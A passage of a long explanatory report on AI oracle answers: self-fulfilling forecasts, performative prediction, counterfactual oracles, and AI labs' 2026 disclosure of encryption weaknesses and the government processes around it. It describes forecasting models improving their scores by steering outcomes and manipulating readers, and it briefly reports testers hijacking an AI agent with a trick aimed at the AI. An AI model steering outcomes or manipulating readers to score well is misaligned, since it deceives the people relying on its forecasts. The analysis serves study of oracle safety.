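| Trial reporting | None | Enrolling patients, which means registering the trial and later posting results, even if it stops early |

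So the company could drop the drug and say nothing. Its executives could not lawfully sell their shares first if the prediction was important enough to move the price, and the company could not go on making misleading statements about the drug's prospects. But a rival with a similar molecule might give it to hundreds of patients without knowing the danger.

Immediate publication can also do harm. The model could be wrong, and a frightening prediction might end a good drug before anyone had tested it. The company could also lose the value of data that took years to collect. People about to take the drug have a stronger claim to the prediction than investors or rivals, so the company should at least tell the drug regulator and the trial's ethics board before it enrols anyone. If it drops the drug because of the prediction, it could publish the suspected mechanism after a short delay and keep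 the laboratory data private. That would warn the rival's patients without giving the rival everything the company knows.

The company might also ask five models the same question and show the regulator only the most encouraging answer. The regulator could detect this by comparing the answers the company submitted with a record made before each consultation. The regulator would have to keep that record confidential, because publishing it would reveal which drugs the company was worried about.

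## Does publishing an answer change whether it is true?

If a drug company published a prediction that one of its compounds damages the heart, the compound would be as harmful as before. But if it published a prediction that it will go bankrupt, its lenders might refuse to renew its loans, making bankruptcy more likely. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it brings about the event it predicts, and self-defeating if it leads people to prevent that event. The main argument for publishing answers is that other people can then check them, but checking is harder when publication changes the outcome being predicted.

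### The 1954 result

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so make it false. If the forecaster allowed for their reaction and published a corrected forecast, people would react to that too, and so on without end.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied this problem for prices. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon's companion paper of the same year dealt with election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a forecast that changes people's behaviour and still comes true.

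Let p be the probability that the forecaster announces, and f(p) the true probability once people have heard it. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof that such a p exists. It needs two assumptions:

- The outcome is bounded. A probability always is, since it lies between 0 and 1.
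- The reaction is continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never causes a jump in the outcome.

Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) its actual probability once p is published. The forecast is right when the gap f(p) − p is zero. The gap can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so if f is continuous, the gap must be zero for at least one value of p.

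Suppose the chance that a bank fails is 0.1 + 0.6p when a forecaster announces a probability p, because nervous depositors withdraw their money. If nobody announces anything, the chance is 10%, so a private forecast of 10% is accurate. Publishing that forecast raises the chance to 16%, and publishing a corrected forecast of 16% raises it to 19.6%. A published forecast is accurate only if p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives p = 25%. The forecaster can therefore publish an accurate forecast, but doing so raises the chance of failure from 10% to 25%.

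Repeated corrections would bring this forecaster steadily closer to 25%, but the theorem doesn't require corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread them on this point. Suppose that announcing a chance p of a traffic jam on a bridge makes the true chance 1 − p, because drivers avoid the bridge when they expect a jam. If a forecaster announces 20%, the true chance is 80%. Correcting the forecast to 80% makes the true chance 20%, and further corrections alternate between the two forever. An initial announcement of 50% would have been correct.

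The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

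There can also be several forecasts that would each be correct if announced. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. Suppose that announcing a 5% risk of a run keeps depositors calm and leaves the risk at 5%, while announcing 90% starts a run and makes the risk 90%. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so whoever picked the forecast would be choosing the bank's level of risk, and checking the forecast's accuracy would never reveal that choice.

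### When no published number is right

Now suppose the government rescues the bank if the announced risk is 50% or more, and a rescue cuts the true risk from 80% to 20%. No published number can be right, because the true risk is 80% after any announcement below 50% and 20% after any other. The theorem doesn't apply here because the reaction jumps at 50%.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the theorem has survived several attacks on its mathematics, but some critics think it hardly ever applies because continuous reactions are so rare. That seems too strong for large crowds. Thousands of depositors will withdraw their money at different levels of announced risk, so total withdrawals may rise fairly smoothly as that risk increases. The critics have a much better case with a single government that follows a fixed rule, or a doctor who treats every patient above a certain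 risk score.

Forecasters can deal with the jump by choosing between forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that, however abruptly people react, a randomised forecaster can always be calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things happen. In the rescue example, it could announce 49% for about half of a large group of such banks and 50% for the rest. About half the banks would then fail, as forecast. But Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Here, they make every bank look about equally risky, when the real risk is 80% for some and 20% for others.

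They would also leave half the banks without a rescue. Announcing 50% for every bank would overstate the risk by 30 percentage points but save far more of them. The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult soothsayers because they want to avoid what the soothsayers predict. If a government asks for that reason, a warning that proves wrong because the government acted on it is a success.

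### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have returned to this problem because their models' predictions influence the data they later use to train new models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction need not be public. A lender that predicts a customer will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the customer never sees the prediction. So a secret forecast can still affect whether it comes true if someone powerful acts on it.

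Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters (its weights) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. They then define three things:

- **Performative risk** is the model's average loss on the data its own use produces: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).
- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk of any model.
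- A **performatively stable** model has the lowest average loss on D(θ), holding that data fixed. Retraining on the data gives the same model back, so this is the counterpart of the 1954 fixed point.

"Performative Prediction" proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Let β be a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the first bank example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6. The forecast's distance from 25% therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each round, from 15 points to 9 to 5.4. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

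Stable and optimal models can differ a lot. If the bank forecast is scored by squared error, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, announcing a 25% risk gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Announcing no risk gives only 0.10, even though the bank then fails 10% of the time, because a rare failure is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score by changing the world steering, as opposed to learning.

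Steering happens to help this bank, but it could ruin a weaker one. If the chance of failure were 0.3 + 0.65p, announcing certain failure (p = 1) would earn the best score and raise the bank's chance of failing from 30% to 95%.

Most recent work tries to weaken the theorem's conditions or find stable points faster. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that depend partly on the model's prediction and partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video. Retraining can recover the independent part even when the model's influence is much stronger, if the developer adds a penalty that keeps predictions small. In the simplest case, the developer can work out the strength of the feedback from two corrections. The bank forecaster moved from 10% to 16% and then to 19.6%. The second step is 0.6 times the first, so the forecaster can go straight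 to 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 25%. In practice this would take data from many similar banks, since a single bank either fails or doesn't, and the estimate could be wrong if depositors' reactions changed between rounds.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) address sudden jumps in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. Sometimes no single stable model exists, and finding one can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. A stable random mixture of models always exists, and their method finds a very accurate one with exponentially fewer trial deployments than earlier methods. The number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits a simple credit score better than a frontier model with billions of parameters.

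Forecasters are also limited in what they can learn from feedback. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, found a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look more accurate in the developer's data than they are for the wider population. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) extends the theory to the margins of error that forecasters attach to predictions. Whether those margins can be trusted depends on the same quantity that governs whether retraining converges.

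Telling a model about feedback may not be enough to make it forecast well. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to forecast the market during the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis, giving them progressively more explanation of how prices can shape the economy they are supposed to reflect. The explanation's effect on accuracy varied between models. These were past markets, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when traders read the forecasts.

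### An oracle that gains nothing by steering

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that this may not hold when the forecast affects the outcome, as in the bank example. One remedy is to change the oracle's training. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training that treats the outcome as given when it adjusts the forecast, so the oracle isn't rewarded for making events more predictable. For the first bank, that would push the forecast towards 25%.

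Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), avoids the problem differently, by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure". When it does, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed unread.

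For the first bank, the oracle would answer 10%, which is honest but becomes wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. When people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5. With training, the oracle's error fell to zero on the erased answers but not on the ones people read.

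Repeated questions can undermine the design. If an erasure hides an answer and the questioner asks a second oracle the same question, people will probably read the second answer and act on it. The first oracle may anticipate this and so predict a world that an oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its future answers would also go unread, which would make it safe to ask again.

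Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base every answer on an extremely unlikely world. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. The questioner in that world would be very frustrated and might behave strangely, and the oracle's answers would reflect that behaviour. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again. This is a good reply, but rarer erasures would slow the oracle's learning, because it learns only from erased answers. The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its score on the current question, which its developers would have to ensure.

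### Which answers does this affect?

| Question | Can publication change the true answer? |
|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | No |
| Does this compound damage the heart? | No |
| Will this share price fall? | Yes, because traders may sell |
| Who will win this election? | Yes, because voters may switch sides or stay at home |
| Will this country attack its neighbour? | Yes, because the neighbour may arm itself, which could deter an attack or provoke one |

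Publishing an answer about a theorem or about chemistry doesn't change whether it is true, so that worry is no reason for secrecy, though there may be other reasons. Whether publication can affect an answer depends more on the question than on the subject. A drug's toxicity is a matter of chemistry, but whether the drug will be on sale in five years depends on investors and regulators who may read the forecast.

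A publication rule for forecasts about people should require forecasters to say whether they assumed that people would read the forecast. If a bank has a 10% chance of failing when the forecast stays secret and a 25% chance when it is published, both numbers can be honest answers. The rule should also set the release date in advance, since anyone who could choose the date could bet against the bank before publishing.

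A published forecast can come true simply because people believed it, so regulators would need a separate way to test the oracle. A developer could deposit some forecasts with an auditor, sealed until the events are over. The test would work only if nobody who knew the forecasts, including the developer, acted on them in the meantime. Sealing a forecast of war or a banking crisis could also mean withholding a warning that might have prevented it, so auditors should test the oracle mainly on questions where less is at stake.

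## What should happen when an answer reveals a dangerous weakness?

Publishing a flaw in an encryption method changes how many people can exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when each found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. They told the US government first. Later they told the public that the weaknesses exist, but kept the details secret.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could be tapping. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one common method, uses multiplication. A computer can multiply two huge primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product at the sizes banks use. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, uses a different calculation.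 AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that nobody has proved that such calculations are hard to reverse.

A large enough quantum computer could break both, so governments had already started moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other mathematical problems. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

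### A rumour about the wrong paper

Anthropic had published cryptographic findings before without much trouble. In July it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered keys that would let an attacker forge signatures in HAWK, a scheme that the US standards agency NIST was still evaluating. It also described the research process, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The decision to publish was easy because no deployed system was at risk.

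In November Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers its draft papers on lattices, and word spread after a workshop at MIT. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI labs were withholding startling cryptographic results, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Over the following weekend about 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) and put up a website promising a statement. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) notes the irony that people took a group formed to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. Elon Musk said he had heard that a leading lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

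The papers Anthropic published on the evening of 30 November had nothing to do with RSA. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the main one describes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. thezvi quotes a critic who called the weeks of secrecy shameful and blamed them for an unnecessary panic.

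For two days it looked like a false alarm. Then on 2 December the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies the most sensitive US government systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) follows the NSA's wording closely. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

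Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. The guess was reasonable but wrong, and it left readers wondering why the NSA would respond to a weakness in the new standards by telling people to adopt them faster.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a better clue that evening. He said AI companies had briefed him but he couldn't share the details. When someone asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography," according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. The next day Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a popular elliptic curve.

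On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up some of the confusion. He said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

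### The request to pause

Also on 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request.

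In a joint statement on 5 December, which OpenAI published, the companies said they had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not mention a request to pause, but argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this argument as an apparent sign that their tests were continuing. The tests could be continuing with a smaller team, which would satisfy half of the reported request.

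A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. According to the article's text, which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent than the other two. The labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused. interstice also highlights a report that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, the voluntary review of covered frontier models already works much like a licence.

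By 6 December, this is who had learned what:

| Who | What they had learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses themselves, from both companies |
| Britain's NCSC | Enough, through classified channels, to call the discovery valid |
| Cloudflare's chief executive | A briefing from AI companies, with details he could not share |
| CIRG's cryptographers | Drafts of the lattice papers, which concern something else |
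| The public | That two labs had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected |

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the algorithms, give the cost of an attack or say whether both labs had found the same weakness.

### When there is no vendor to tell

Security researchers handle dangerous flaws in ordinary software through a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch and sends it to customers. The finder then publishes the details. A deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, it publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that customers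 have time to install it.

This works well when one company can make the repair. In 2025 government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could take over a session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick aimed at the AI itself. OpenAI ran the product, so it could fix the flaws for every customer.

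Keeping a weakness secret while it is being fixed is harder when many vendors are involved. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a design flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He secretly brought the main vendors together, and they released patches on the same day in July. He asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them guessed the flaw correctly and posted his guess within two weeks.

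A mathematical weakness in RSA would be harder still to fix, because no patch could repair it. Thousands of organisations have written software that uses RSA, and their customers would have to replace it with a method based on different mathematics. NIST can publish a new standard, but each organisation has to install it, which means finding every place where it uses the old method, including in equipment whose software nobody can update. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method before either can stop using the old one. Whitehouse compared the job to having to touch "every piece of software that communicates over the internet", according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*.

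Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more money and expertise than almost anyone, plan to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier this year brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030 and has not changed that date since the discovery. A 90-day deadline would therefore expire years before most of the repairs were finished.

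Replacing the encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. A spy agency can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when it learns how. Keeping the method secret delays the decryption, and moving to new encryption sooner reduces how much more vulnerable traffic the agency can record.

### Buying time

Secrecy gives defenders time. If the labs published their methods now, a well-funded attacker might need only months to use them, while defenders would need years to respond. The labs can also keep the weaknesses secret without leaving defenders helpless, because the remedy is already public, and a bank can replace RSA without knowing how an attack on it works.

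But the bank does need a reason to hurry. Gongora's colleagues, who are developing a new encryption product, found that organisations agree they must act but then ask whether they can wait a few more years. The phrase "some cryptographic systems" gives them little reason to act sooner. A hospital that can afford to replace only one old system this year can't tell from the official statements whether to choose the one that uses RSA or the one that uses elliptic curves. People who heard Prince's remark know slightly more, and those the labs briefed privately may know a lot more.

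Vague warnings also cause alarm, as the rumours about RSA showed. Knodel blames people who speculated instead of waiting for the cryptographers' assessment, and thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. That advice would have prevented a weekend of alarm over the lattice papers. It would have worked less well the following week, because people who waited would still have had no assessment of the other findings from independent experts, only the word of two companies and of government agencies. Britain's confirmation helps, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans and is part of GCHQ, which breaks codes as well as protecting them.

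The NSA also has both jobs, and a weakness in RSA would threaten American secrets but might let the agency read foreign ones. Nobody has shown that a wish to read foreign secrets influenced its request, and fear of theft is enough to explain it. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen attack code in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month before publication, but a month afterwards the WannaCry attack used the code to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. A small team gives a thief fewer people and machines to target, but it also puts the NSA in a good position to learn of each new weakness before anyone who might want it fixed.

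Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, separates two things that the NSA's request runs together. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten deployed systems, particularly when people need time to assess them and prepare. She opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptographers trust a method because capable people have tried to break it and failed, so a pause would stop the testing that justifies the trust. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

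OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement, and her argument supports their case for continuing to test. But she also credits the strength of cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and there is no public sign that the December findings have had either. A pause still has the advantage that a lab can't lose a method it never worked out. Whether that outweighs the lost testing depends mainly on how soon somebody else would find the same thing.

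The labs could tell outsiders more without revealing an attack. CIRG asked them to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A full list of the systems that resisted would identify the weak ones by omission, so the labs could not publish it yet, but they could show it to a few independent cryptographers now. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their methods, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws. Finally, they could name the affected algorithms. This would narrow an attacker's search, though probably not by much, since Prince has already publicly pointed to the two main candidates.

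### How long before someone else finds it?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret attack tools and the flaws they relied on. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

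*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimates that 15% to 20% of software flaws are found by at least two parties within a year. The estimate is based on more than 4,300 flaws reported in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

Much of the gap probably comes from the samples. RAND's flaws came from a private collection whose owners wanted to find flaws that others would miss. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would not have counted a rival spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many researchers examine with similar tools, so duplicates were more likely.

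Both studies are from before AI models could do this work, and the rate may now be much higher. To see how quickly a small monthly risk accumulates, suppose that there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds a given weakness. The chance that it stays undiscovered for a year is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, which is 0.54, so the chance of rediscovery is about 46%. The table compares this with the 2017 rates over the periods that matter for encryption:

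| Rate | By mid-2027, when the two labs plan to have moved | Within a year | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 3% | 6% | 21% |
| Herr and colleagues, 15–20% a year | 9–12% | 15–20% | 48–59% |
| Assumed, 5% a month | 30% | 46% | 91% |

At RAND's rate, secrecy would probably protect most systems until they had moved. At 5% a month, it would probably protect the labs but almost no one who waited for the 2030 deadlines.

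No comparable figure exists yet for how often weaknesses found by AI are discovered independently, but early cases suggest the rate is high. When Anthropic disclosed its attack on HAWK in July, another team had already attacked the same scheme independently using GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The two attacks used different mathematical methods, so keeping one secret would not have protected HAWK from the other.

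The December findings are more worrying because they concern systems in use. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses during what they describe only as "recent months". If they found the same weakness, the second discovery came within months of the first. If they found different ones, widely used cryptography has more weaknesses than people thought, and a third laboratory may find another. The sample is biased, since these two laboratories have some of the strongest models in the world and nobody would have heard about a weakness that only one laboratory found and hid. But the companies most likely to catch up with them will have similar models.

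The announcement itself may set off a race, as news of Anthropic's progress did with the Millennium problems. The monthly chance in the example is therefore probably not a constant 5%, but would rise after a public warning and as computing gets cheaper. This is a reason to use the time well and to avoid a warning so vague that few defenders act on it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When the US government learns of a flaw that the public doesn't know about, it has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose it or keep it for spying and police work. This procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, dates from 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017. "Equities" here means agencies' interests in the outcome.

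Ten bodies sit on its Equities Review Board. They are the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA and the FBI take part through their departments. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or restricting it.
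2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, they have seven more to settle the matter among themselves.
4. If they can't, the board decides by consensus, or failing that by a majority vote of the agencies with a stake.
5. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.
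6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If it is to restrict, the board reviews the decision every year.

The charter lists four groups of criteria. The first is defence, including how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor could fix it. The second is the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The third is the risk to the government's relations with companies if they learn that it knew about the flaw, and the fourth is the risk to its relations with other countries. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

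It is hard to tell how often the government follows its default of disclosing flaws. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how serious the other 9% were, or how long it had used any of the 91% before disclosing them. A 2019 law requires an annual report to Congress with an unclassified appendix. The first appendix to become public showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The appendix omitted the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the percentage it disclosed.

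Critics disagree about what is wrong with the process. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who worked on cybersecurity in the White House, proposed in 2016 to move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security because the NSA is a major user of undisclosed flaws. Others object that the process exempts flaws covered by agreements with private companies or foreign partners. The FBI relied on a similar gap in 2016, when it paid a contractor to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone and then said it didn't know enough about the method to submit it for review. By contrast, the security researchers Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that the process seriously hampers intelligence agencies and does little for security, and that disclosing a flaw can help foreign targets discover past operations that used it.

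### Does it cover a flaw that a company's AI found?

On paper, it might. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which could include a report from a company. It also requires agencies to tell the NSA about flaws in any cryptographic function the NSA has approved, and the NSA then submits them. The NSA has approved forms of both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

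The rest of the process is poorly suited to a mathematical weakness. Its main remedy is to tell the vendor, but a mathematical weakness has no vendor. The exception for private agreements could apply if the labs shared their findings under a confidentiality agreement. The government could also argue that a theorem that somewhat weakens RSA is not yet a flaw in any particular system.

The charter lets the board choose intermediate options, such as releasing advice on protection without revealing the flaw, or informing allied governments at a classified level. The government did both in December. But OpenAI and Anthropic described only "close consultation on what to disclose and when", without mentioning an equities review, so the public can't tell whether ten bodies weighed the decision or the NSA mostly made it alone. The government could say which happened without revealing anything about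 the mathematics. It could also commit to the annual review that the charter requires for restricted flaws, and say each year whether the reasons for secrecy still hold.

The process binds only the government. OpenAI and Anthropic could still publish the findings after a vote to restrict them, unless some other law prevented it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the NSA and academic cryptographers fought over whether any law could prevent such publication. A vote to disclose would release only what the government knows, which may not include everything the companies know.

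## Can a government make privately found knowledge secret?

The US government can't classify information just because it is dangerous. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that others produced for it. When OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in encryption in 2026, officials could classify the government's own files on the subject, but the order gave them no obvious authority over the companies' copies.

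Two statutes let the government make privately found knowledge secret. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear knowledge, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions that people try to patent. In other fields, the government has relied mostly on export rules, conditions attached to research money, and requests for voluntary secrecy.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category until officials remove it. Because the definition doesn't mention who produced the data, many lawyers think a bomb design that a private individual works out at home is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, an idea known as the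 born-secret doctrine.

The Act mainly punishes people for passing on Restricted Data, not for thinking of it. They commit the offence if they have "reason to believe" that somebody will use the data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit this offence.

The Energy Department's rules make secrecy less automatic than the doctrine suggests. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must determine in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data, and can't delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice that it has made a determination, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, but the notice needn't give any details. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that the secretary only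 recognises a secret that already existed, but the person who found the information may have no way of knowing it is secret until the secretary decides.

In 2001 the department used this power on SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately. That seems to be the only publicly known use.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had used only public information. The managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

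On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, blocking publication while the case continued. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but found that the article also contained ideas vital to the bomb that were not public. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in picking out the relevant facts and asking the right questions. This reasoning matters for AI because a model can select and combine facts in the same way for anyone who asks.

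Warren thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. To show how long a dead end can last, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left an essential step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not think the article would let someone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many specialists.

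Warren's central argument compared two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would damage press freedom, but people could later repair the damage. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". But this argument can justify almost any restraint if the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely. Warren did find that publication could speed up other countries' weapons programmes, but that harm is far less severe than annihilation.

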